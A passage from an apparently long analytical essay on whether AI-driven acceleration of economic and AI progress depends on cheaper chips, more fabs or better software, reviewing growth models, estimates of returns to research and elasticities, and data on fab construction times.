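If the elasticity of substitution between research and hardware is below 1, a fixed supply of hardware limits output. At 0.5, even unlimited research can only double output, and after that output can grow no faster than hardware does. This is the best theoretical case for the weak version of the gating claim, that total computing power must grow. It doesn't support the strong version, that chip factory costs must fall, because more hardware can come from building more fabs at the same price.

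Cheaper chips alone would not keep growth accelerating if people, data or some other input stayed scarce. If hardware grows tenfold while everything else stays the same, the value of one more unit of hardware (v) falls by 97% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, compared with 34% at an elasticity of 2. At 0.5, the price of hardware (p) would therefore also have to fall by 97% just to keep v/p constant.

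### Do machines have to take over every task?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this idea to automation. Machines do some of the many tasks in production and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. The tasks that people still do are then "weak links", which limit output however good machines get at the others.

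In this model, automation can continue indefinitely without accelerating growth. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy can settle into steady exponential growth. Labour can still earn about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to people are scarce and therefore expensive.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. This happens if machines do every task in producing goods while technology improves at a steady pace set by other factors. In the reinvestment model, a Type I explosion corresponds to v/p rising by the same percentage every year. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity on a fixed date. This happens if machines also do every task in research, so that output funds research and research raises output.

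Partial automation can be enough if the elasticity is exactly 1. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and a 1% increase in existing ideas makes research 0.5% more productive. Output then reaches infinity in finite time if 1% more ideas raise output by more than 0.5%. Above an elasticity of 1, people aren't essential, and under fairly general conditions capital accumulation alone makes growth explode.

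### How fast the weak links disappear

Most evidence for the whole economy puts the elasticity below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3. Estimates for capital and labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between individual tasks should be lower still, because the estimates for capital and labour include the effect of switching tasks to machines.

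They also note that computers' share of income in American business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this decline. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free computing would raise output by only about 3% (1/0.97 ≈ 1.03) if computers did the same tasks as today and everything else stayed the same.

But AI may change which tasks computers do, so the income share of past computers is a poor guide to what AI could add. Jones and Tonetti's own historical work supports this objection. They estimate that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950. The figure relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

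In their simulation, growth accelerates for at least 50 years as automation produces more ideas and those ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the wider economy since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, who worked on all three of these papers, argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

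Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti assume too slow a pace of automation. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year in 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Only the second forecast reaches the 20–30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate, that Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* cites as the mark of transformative AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement mainly to how seriously economists take weak links.

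Both sides can accept the same equations and still disagree about how soon AI and robots will be able to do nearly every task. If that happens soon, an elasticity of 0.3 matters much less than it would if people still had to do a few tasks for decades. Historical data can't settle the question, because no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of work.

### Acceleration without cheaper chips

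*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly why the price of compute need not fall. It models the loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. The model measures each link in a loop by the percentage its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying these percentages along a loop gives the loop's strength, and growth accelerates if the total strength of all the loops is above 1. In the reinvestment model, the corresponding number is 1 + φ.

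In one feedback loop, better AI raises output, some of that output pays for more chips, and more chips make AI better. Suppose 1% more computing power makes AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable raises output by 3%. The strength of the loop is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is above 1, so growth accelerates even if chips never get cheaper and software never improves. The numbers are invented, but the example contradicts the middle version of the gating claim, that the unit cost of compute must fall, because a rise in v can substitute for a fall in p.

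Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop already operates in individual AI companies, which earn more as their models improve and can buy more chips without raising the price much. This is harder for the industry as a whole, because prices rise when every company wants more chips at once, as they did for memory in 2026.

The model also allows for growth spurts. Suppose an AI system depends on two necessary processes, and AI research can improve only one of them. Progress accelerates until the improved process accounts for almost none of the system's total computation, then stalls because the other has not improved.

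Growth at AI companies doesn't yet appear to sustain itself through AI research alone. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for it to do so, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, though it has been rising. The inputs to that estimate are uncertain, and the first attempts to measure how well researchers can replace computing power in AI research were inconclusive.

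### Signs of an approaching singularity

If growth were about to accelerate, economic statistics should eventually show it. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, proposed six signs to look for:

- capital can easily replace labour, with an elasticity above 1
- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps at an increasing rate
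- computers and software make up a rising share of capital
- more productivity growth is escaping the official statistics

He concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the tests with newer American data. It keeps the second, third and fifth signs. It leaves out the first and last because they are hard to measure, and the fourth because an economy run by machines might need less capital per unit of output, not more. It adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12 indicators.

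| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computers' share of equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total productivity and labour productivity; energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

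The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It rated two indicators as strong evidence, but both were continuing long upward trends. The lab fits its baseline trend to data up to 2019 but holds it flat after 2010, so an indicator can score as strong evidence just by rising as it did before. Output and productivity, which would have to accelerate in any of the models, had not moved away from their recent levels.

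One of the neutral indicators is especially relevant to fabs. It measures the share of spending on electronics that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. If the share reached 100%, machines would be making more machines without human labour, so people would no longer be a weak link in producing hardware. By July 2026 the share was flat or slightly falling.

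## Could better software start the acceleration without cheaper chips?

Better software might accelerate AI progress without new chips, but the evidence is nearly balanced. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement in their software lets the same chips do more research. If that effect is strong enough, every version of the gating claim is false for AI progress, even the weak version, that total computing power must grow. The main doubt is whether AI researchers could keep making discoveries without more chips for experiments.

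### How the same chips could do more research

In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg described a "software-limited" singularity, in which computers become fast enough for human-level AI before anyone knows how to program it. Once someone writes the program, existing machines can run many copies at once, so progress doesn't have to wait for new hardware.

In a software intelligence explosion, those copies also improve their own software. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, counts as software everything except computing power, including training methods, synthetic data and better ways of using a finished model.

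80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that fewer than 10,000 people probably work on the most advanced AI, and that if AI could do the work of a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of them. If these AI engineers then found a way to do the same work on half as many chips, the data centres could run twice as many engineers to look for the next improvement.

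That improvement is usually harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

### Why the returns parameter matters

The returns parameter, r, compares these two effects. (It has nothing to do with the exponent r in the earlier formula for combining inputs.) It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Algorithmic efficiency, the usual measure of software progress, doubles when AI can reach the same capability with half as much computing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate r:

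r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers doubles whenever efficiency doubles, and nothing else limits them. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

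| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to ×4 | Months to ×16 | Months to ×1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 13.1 | 31.7 | 148 |
| 1 | The same | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 11.3 | 20.4 | 37.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 10.2 | 15.4 | 19.8 |

Growth on a fixed stock of chips is hyperexponential above 1 and slows down below 1. The early months look similar in every row, so even good data from the start of an explosion might not be enough to tell which path AI was on.

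Published estimates of r are mostly close to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include 1, while the range for language models, 1.07–3.21, starts just above it.

Even a short software explosion could matter. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress with computing power held constant. It concludes that progress over one year would probably be more than three times as fast as the recent pace, and might be more than ten times as fast, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works. Because recent progress came from both software and more computing power, tripling the pace on fixed chips would require about six years' worth of software progress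 in one year.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which use computing power. Without chips to test their ideas on, a million researchers might achieve little more than a thousand would.

Even a mild dependence on chips makes acceleration harder. Suppose computing counts for two-thirds of research and labour for one-third, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), and r must exceed 3 before progress accelerates. According to a forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, this adjustment cuts the effective returns to about a third of their original value, which is below 1.

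If the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power also limits how fast software can improve. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates how much faster software could improve with unlimited AI researchers and today's chips, assuming labour and computing start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress (today = 1) |
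|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | No limit |

Estimates for other industries give maximum speeds between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI suggests, based on an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, that an explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. As progress approached the maximum speed, research effort would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow again.

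### Could AI researchers get by with fewer experiments?

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

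He also argues that companies could reorganise research around abundant labour. Estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually find production methods that suit the inputs they have. Finding those methods takes people years, but fast AI systems might do it in weeks. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. One route to better AI that avoids large experiments would be enough.

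More efficient software also allows more experiments on the same chips. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing to train, researchers can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. A sceptic could answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and that their number won't rise if the largest models stay the same size. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have kept improving.

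That is good evidence that researchers can learn from smaller experiments, but weaker evidence about what they could do with a fixed supply of chips, because the total computing power for research grew throughout those years.

Davidson's other main argument is that the maximum speeds in the table are implausibly low. He doubts that trillions of extremely capable researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and finds even a limit of 30-fold somewhat implausible. He bases this on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low limit. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing would barely slow progress until the AI workforce was about 100,000 times as large as the human one.

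He gives a 10–40% chance to a software intelligence explosion, despite the need for experiments. He defines this as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware. If software improved threefold a year, that rise would take more than ten years, so progress could speed up considerably without meeting his definition.

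### What four AI companies' choices suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each company's mix of staff and computing changed with wages and the price of computing.

They assume companies choose the cheapest mix of the two that produces a given amount of research, so they can estimate the elasticity from how much the mix changes when relative prices change.

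They tried two versions of the model, which gave opposite answers.

| | Computing power as the input | Large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| What research needs besides staff | Any computing power | Experiments near the size of the largest models |
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Meaning | Staff can easily replace computing | Staff can hardly replace experiments at all |
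| Software explosion on fixed chips | Possible if returns are high enough | Implausible |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can imply an elasticity above or below 1, depending on whether we use the price of a unit of computing or the price of an experiment the size of the largest training run. Suppose, as an invented example, that the price of computing halves, wages double, the largest run grows tenfold and a company spends a larger share of its budget on computing. A unit of computing now costs a quarter as much relative to wages. If we use this price, the company has shifted its spending towards an input that got cheaper, which implies an elasticity above 1. An experiment the size of the largest run costs five times as much as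 before, or 2.5 times as much relative to wages. If we use this price instead, the company spends a larger share on an input that got more expensive, which implies an elasticity below 1.

Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs cut its estimate from 2.58 to about zero. If that version were correct, the estimate should not have changed.

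The second version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies change it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing and final training runs used 10%. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of research. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but could distort both results if it changed.

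### What data would decide the question?

AI companies could settle much of this by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing, but such trials would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Small changes would reveal little about the elasticity, though. If the two inputs have equal weight, doubling the researchers raises output by between a third and a half whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2, and few managers could guess the gain accurately enough to tell which. A trial with a tenfold change would separate the two cases much better.

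Most of the relevant records are secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public measures of how much AI research AI performs and how the company allocates its computing. These would help, but an average share can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

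### What if progress depends on computing after all?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen if experiments were the only limit on software progress. It measures AI by its time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power used for AI research and training also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

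They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would not be able to do tasks that take a person a month until 2033, instead of 2029. If AI had to succeed at those tasks 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

A comparison of different-sized models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, found that time horizons rose with training computing roughly as the forecasting model requires. That supports the link between larger training runs and longer tasks, but doesn't test whether AI researchers could find better algorithms without more experiments. The forecasting model assumes that a software intelligence explosion can't happen, so its forecasts aren't evidence against one. They do show how much the weak version of the gating claim would matter if experiments were the limit, because slower growth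 in chip supply would then slow both training and research.

### Cheaper AI workers are not enough

Tadepalli examines a different obstacle, the research tasks that AI can't yet do. His model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, AI that does half of them can raise output at most about sixfold, however efficient it is. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, leaving less for each.

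Tadepalli estimated the returns on each separately. For capability, he used time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software. He combined this with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, which implied that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

| | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
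| Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

An explosion requires both numbers to exceed 1. Both did in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. In another 37%, only the efficiency number failed to exceed 1. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make one more likely.

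### How fast is software improving?

Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, more than all the other inputs together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. Other estimates, collected by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues, differ widely. The last two columns show the r each estimate would imply if research input grew 2.4-fold or threefold a year. The 2.4-fold rate is roughly the growth in staff at AI companies, and the threefold rate also allows for faster growth in computing.

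| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | r at 2.4-fold input growth | r at threefold input growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on larger training runs, 2012–2023 | ×1.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training needed to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | ×2.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Initial training on text | ×3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Cost of running AI at a fixed science score | ×3.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | ×3.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
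| Computing needed for a given capability (*A Rosetta Stone*) | ×6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | ×10 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The figure in the first row is so low because many improvements work much better in large models than in small ones. In the study behind it, algorithms became about 6,900 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grew with the size of the training run. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest runs could not keep growing, so new ideas of this kind might bring smaller gains. But researchers may have focused on methods suited to large runs because they expected more computing power, and they might look for other methods if they stopped getting more chips.

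Davidson thinks the correction is small if companies compare each year's algorithms with those of the year before, because training runs don't grow much in a single year. In his invented example, new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient at the new scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old one. That reduces r by about a quarter, because ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.76. An r of 2 would stay well above 1, the threshold for acceleration, but an r of 1.2 would fall below it, to about 0.9.

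The sixfold estimate also lowers the threshold calculated by Cunningham and colleagues. Assuming threefold efficiency gains and an r of 1, they find that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index must make research 15% more productive. With sixfold gains and the same inputs, r would be 1.6 and the threshold about 9%, almost exactly their estimate of a one-point rise's current effect.

However, that estimate of the current effect is probably too high. It spreads a fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points on the index (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Anthropic's engineers reported that rise themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely exaggerated. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

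### Efficient models from companies with more chips

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, adds that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply there notes that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

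A training run of that size is cheap by industry standards. If a chip does 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of its peak and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. One such run would equal about 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

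Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but some goes to the experiments that make the next model efficient. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures show that a company can make much better models without much larger training runs, but not that it could have found the better methods without more chips.

The recent speed-up in AI progress isn't good evidence of a software explosion either. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The growth rate rose around April 2024, about when companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to rely more on reinforcement learning. That change of method could explain a single rise in the growth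 rate, and computing power was growing rapidly throughout.

### Would the economy accelerate too?

A software intelligence explosion would make AI capability grow hyperexponentially, at least for a while. Technology and the economy might not follow, because they depend on more than AI research.

AI might get much better at AI research without getting much better at other work, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. AI can practise speeding up programs or proving theorems millions of times because computers can check the results quickly, but a business strategy or a medical treatment takes longer to check. Software efficiency could therefore rise quickly while the capabilities that matter to most employers improved slowly. The wider effects look small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected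 their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

Even broadly capable AI would be limited by the parts of the economy that did not improve. Suppose AI took over tasks that account for a third of all income and did them in unlimited amounts for free. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output would rise by 50% (1 / (1 − ⅓) = 1.5) and then stop rising unless something else improved. Spread over five years, that would add about 8 percentage points to annual growth, which would be an extraordinary boom, but growth would not keep accelerating.

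Science could accelerate more than output, at least in fields that need little equipment. 80,000 Hours compares the world's roughly 10 million scientists with the hundreds of millions of AI researchers that an intelligence explosion might produce. It also reports a Forethought estimate that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years. Mathematics and software could advance very quickly, but drug trials, materials tests and new power stations would still take physical work and time.

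For the whole economy to keep accelerating, machines would also have to do that physical work, including building more machines. 80,000 Hours expects a software-only explosion to fade fairly quickly as returns diminish, while growth driven by robots that build factories, solar panels and chip fabs could continue until it reached physical limits. Total computing power would have to grow in that case, so the weak version of the gating claim could still hold for lasting economic acceleration even if it fails for the start of an AI acceleration.

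Better software would also make expensive chips easier to afford, because doubling a chip's revenue helps its owner as much as halving its price. If a chip cost $2 an hour to run and did work worth $20 an hour, it would be worth building many more fabs, even at today's prices. That would stop being true once AI work was so plentiful that another chip would bring in less than it cost.

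## Could AI make chips cheaper and fabs quicker to build?

AI could plausibly make chips much cheaper by improving their design, because existing fabs can often print a new design within months. It would probably do less to speed up fab construction, at least for the first few years. A fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, and much of that time goes on physical work and testing. Over a decade or more, robots that build fabs, power stations and other robots could make chip production grow many times faster than today.

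### Two loops through hardware

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress, one involving software and two involving chips.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips run more AI researchers, which design even better chips, while the number of fabs stays the same. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of building and running fabs, including mining the raw materials. More fabs make more chips, which run more AI.

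| Loop | Main delay today | Chance that the loop alone would make progress accelerate | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Changing the production line (months), then making the chips (many months) | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building fabs (years) | 80% | 10^5-fold on Earth |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 90% if all three loops run together, but calls this estimate very rough. The estimate leaves out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

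Chip production is the slowest feedback loop and also the one most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many fabs. That puts it at the threshold for acceleration, where the returns parameter r equals 1. Any improvement in the robots would push it past that threshold, unless scarce materials offset the gain.

Chips of the current kind could improve about 100-fold, or a millionfold if they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If performance per dollar kept growing 49% a year, a 100-fold gain would take about 12 years and a millionfold gain about 35. Chip production could grow 100,000-fold before it ran short of energy on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's output would allow another billionfold increase.

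Delays also differ within the chip technology loop. A fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but an improvement by ASML takes effect only after ASML builds new machines and fabs install them. Once better chips exist, they spread quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, so chips less than a year old provide about 70% of it.

### Moore's law needed 18 times the research

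Most of the evidence on returns to chip research comes from Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth of transistor density with research effort, which they measured as the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers divided by the wages of skilled workers. Density doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971.

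These figures imply very high returns to research, although people often cite them as evidence that ideas are running out. Density doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled only 4.2 times (2^4.2 ≈ 18), so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of density. Forethought gives the same ratio for computing power per dollar.

Suppose AI did all chip research, spending on chips stayed constant, and each doubling of performance per dollar eventually doubled the number of AI researchers. With returns of 5, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before (2^(1/5)/2 ≈ 0.57). If the first took the current 1.7 years, the fourth would take about four months. A batch of wafers can spend months in the fab, so manufacturing delays would limit progress from then on.

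Returns of five are too high for AI researchers alone, because chip research also needs tools, materials and test wafers. If labour makes up a third of the research input and the elasticity of substitution is 1, returns to labour alone are about 1.7, which is still enough for acceleration. They fall below 1 if labour makes up less than a fifth. If the elasticity were below 1, a fixed number of laboratories would cap the speed of research.

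### Have the returns lasted?

Returns to research depend on which measure of progress we use. The table divides the growth rate of each measure by the growth rate of research effort, as in the formula for r. Effort grew about 7% a year between 1971 and 2014. The last column assumes 20% a year, because effort may have grown faster since AI chips became so profitable.

| What improved | Yearly gain | Returns if effort grows 7% a year | Returns if effort grows 20% a year |
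|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 1971–2014 | 41% | 5.1 | – |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since the early 2010s | 32% | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 49% | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| Transistor density, TSMC's 2 nm to A14, 2025–2028 | 6% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

By this measure, research on making transistors smaller no longer yields enough improvement to sustain acceleration. Research on chips as a whole still does, but much of that improvement came from the one-time switch to chips built for AI arithmetic. The 65% chance of acceleration therefore depends mainly on how many more gains of that size remain to be found, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

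AI would also have to learn the work. Forethought expects AI to do so later than in software, partly because chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice instead of writing it down. The tasks are also more varied, and an AI can't check its own work quickly when the test is a physical experiment.

### What AI has contributed so far

AlphaEvolve, one of the better-documented examples of AI improving chip design, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and keeps the changes that test well. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's AI chip. Engineers confirmed that the simpler circuit worked. However, Google's ordinary design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

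AlphaEvolve's larger gains came from software. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. It also made one routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. This implies that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so the rest of the process limited the benefit, as a weak link does in the growth models.

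Chipmakers use AI to find defects and trace their causes, but they treat yield data as a trade secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI helps.

The fab builder Exyte makes a digital model of a plant before construction begins. Exyte, which sells this service, says in *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* that such a model of a large German fab will save millions of dollars a year in running costs. It gives no figure for construction time saved.

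### From a plan to a working fab

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. He said there were "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki.

The first stage of building a fab is design and permits. According to McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply*, permits add only a few months, because a company can apply for some of them while it builds. By contrast, *No Permits No Fabs*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that American environmental, health and safety rules will slow the construction of fabs, though it acknowledges that they serve important purposes.

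The company then puts up the building and, after that, installs the tools. A large fab can hold 2,000 tools with an average of 50 pipes, cables and other connections each, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. That makes 100,000 connections. The company has to order the most complex tools long before the building is ready, because an EUV machine takes a year or more to arrive and months to install.

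A finished fab still makes many faulty chips. Engineers raise the yield by running wafers, finding what went wrong, changing the process and running more. If a wafer takes three months to go through all its steps, they see the full effect of a change only four times a year. Trying many changes at once and testing parts of the process separately helps, but a fault at one step may not show up until hundreds of steps later.

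Build times vary widely by country. The figures below are hard to compare across columns because the sources use different start and end points.

| Place | Average of fabs built 1990–2020, groundbreaking to production | 28 nm fab, start of construction to first production | Recent fabs, including permits and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | – | – |
| South Korea | 20 months | – | – |
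| Taiwan | 21 months | 12–16 months | 19–20 months |
| Mainland China | – | 12–16 months | – |
| United States | 24 months | 24 months or more | 38 months |
| Europe | – | 24 months or more | 34 months |
| Southeast Asia | 26 months | – | – |

The first column comes from CSET's study of 635 fabs, which TrendForce summarises. The second comes from McKinsey Global Institute and the third from Exyte.

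A fab takes 38 months to build in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock, neither of which is a physical limit. Robots could work at night, but they couldn't make a government issue permits sooner. In CSET's older data, American fabs took only about an eighth longer than Taiwanese ones, which also suggests that much of today's gap is avoidable.

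Strong demand can shorten schedules too. Focus Taiwan reported that in January 2026 TSMC moved the start of production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027, after American customers pressed it to hurry. In October it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028, according to Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. That is only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, though TSMC may have begun preparing earlier.

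A newcomer needs much longer than an established chipmaker. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expected Terafab to take five to ten years. AI might help newcomers most, if it could supply the experience they lack.

### How many EUV machines can ASML make?

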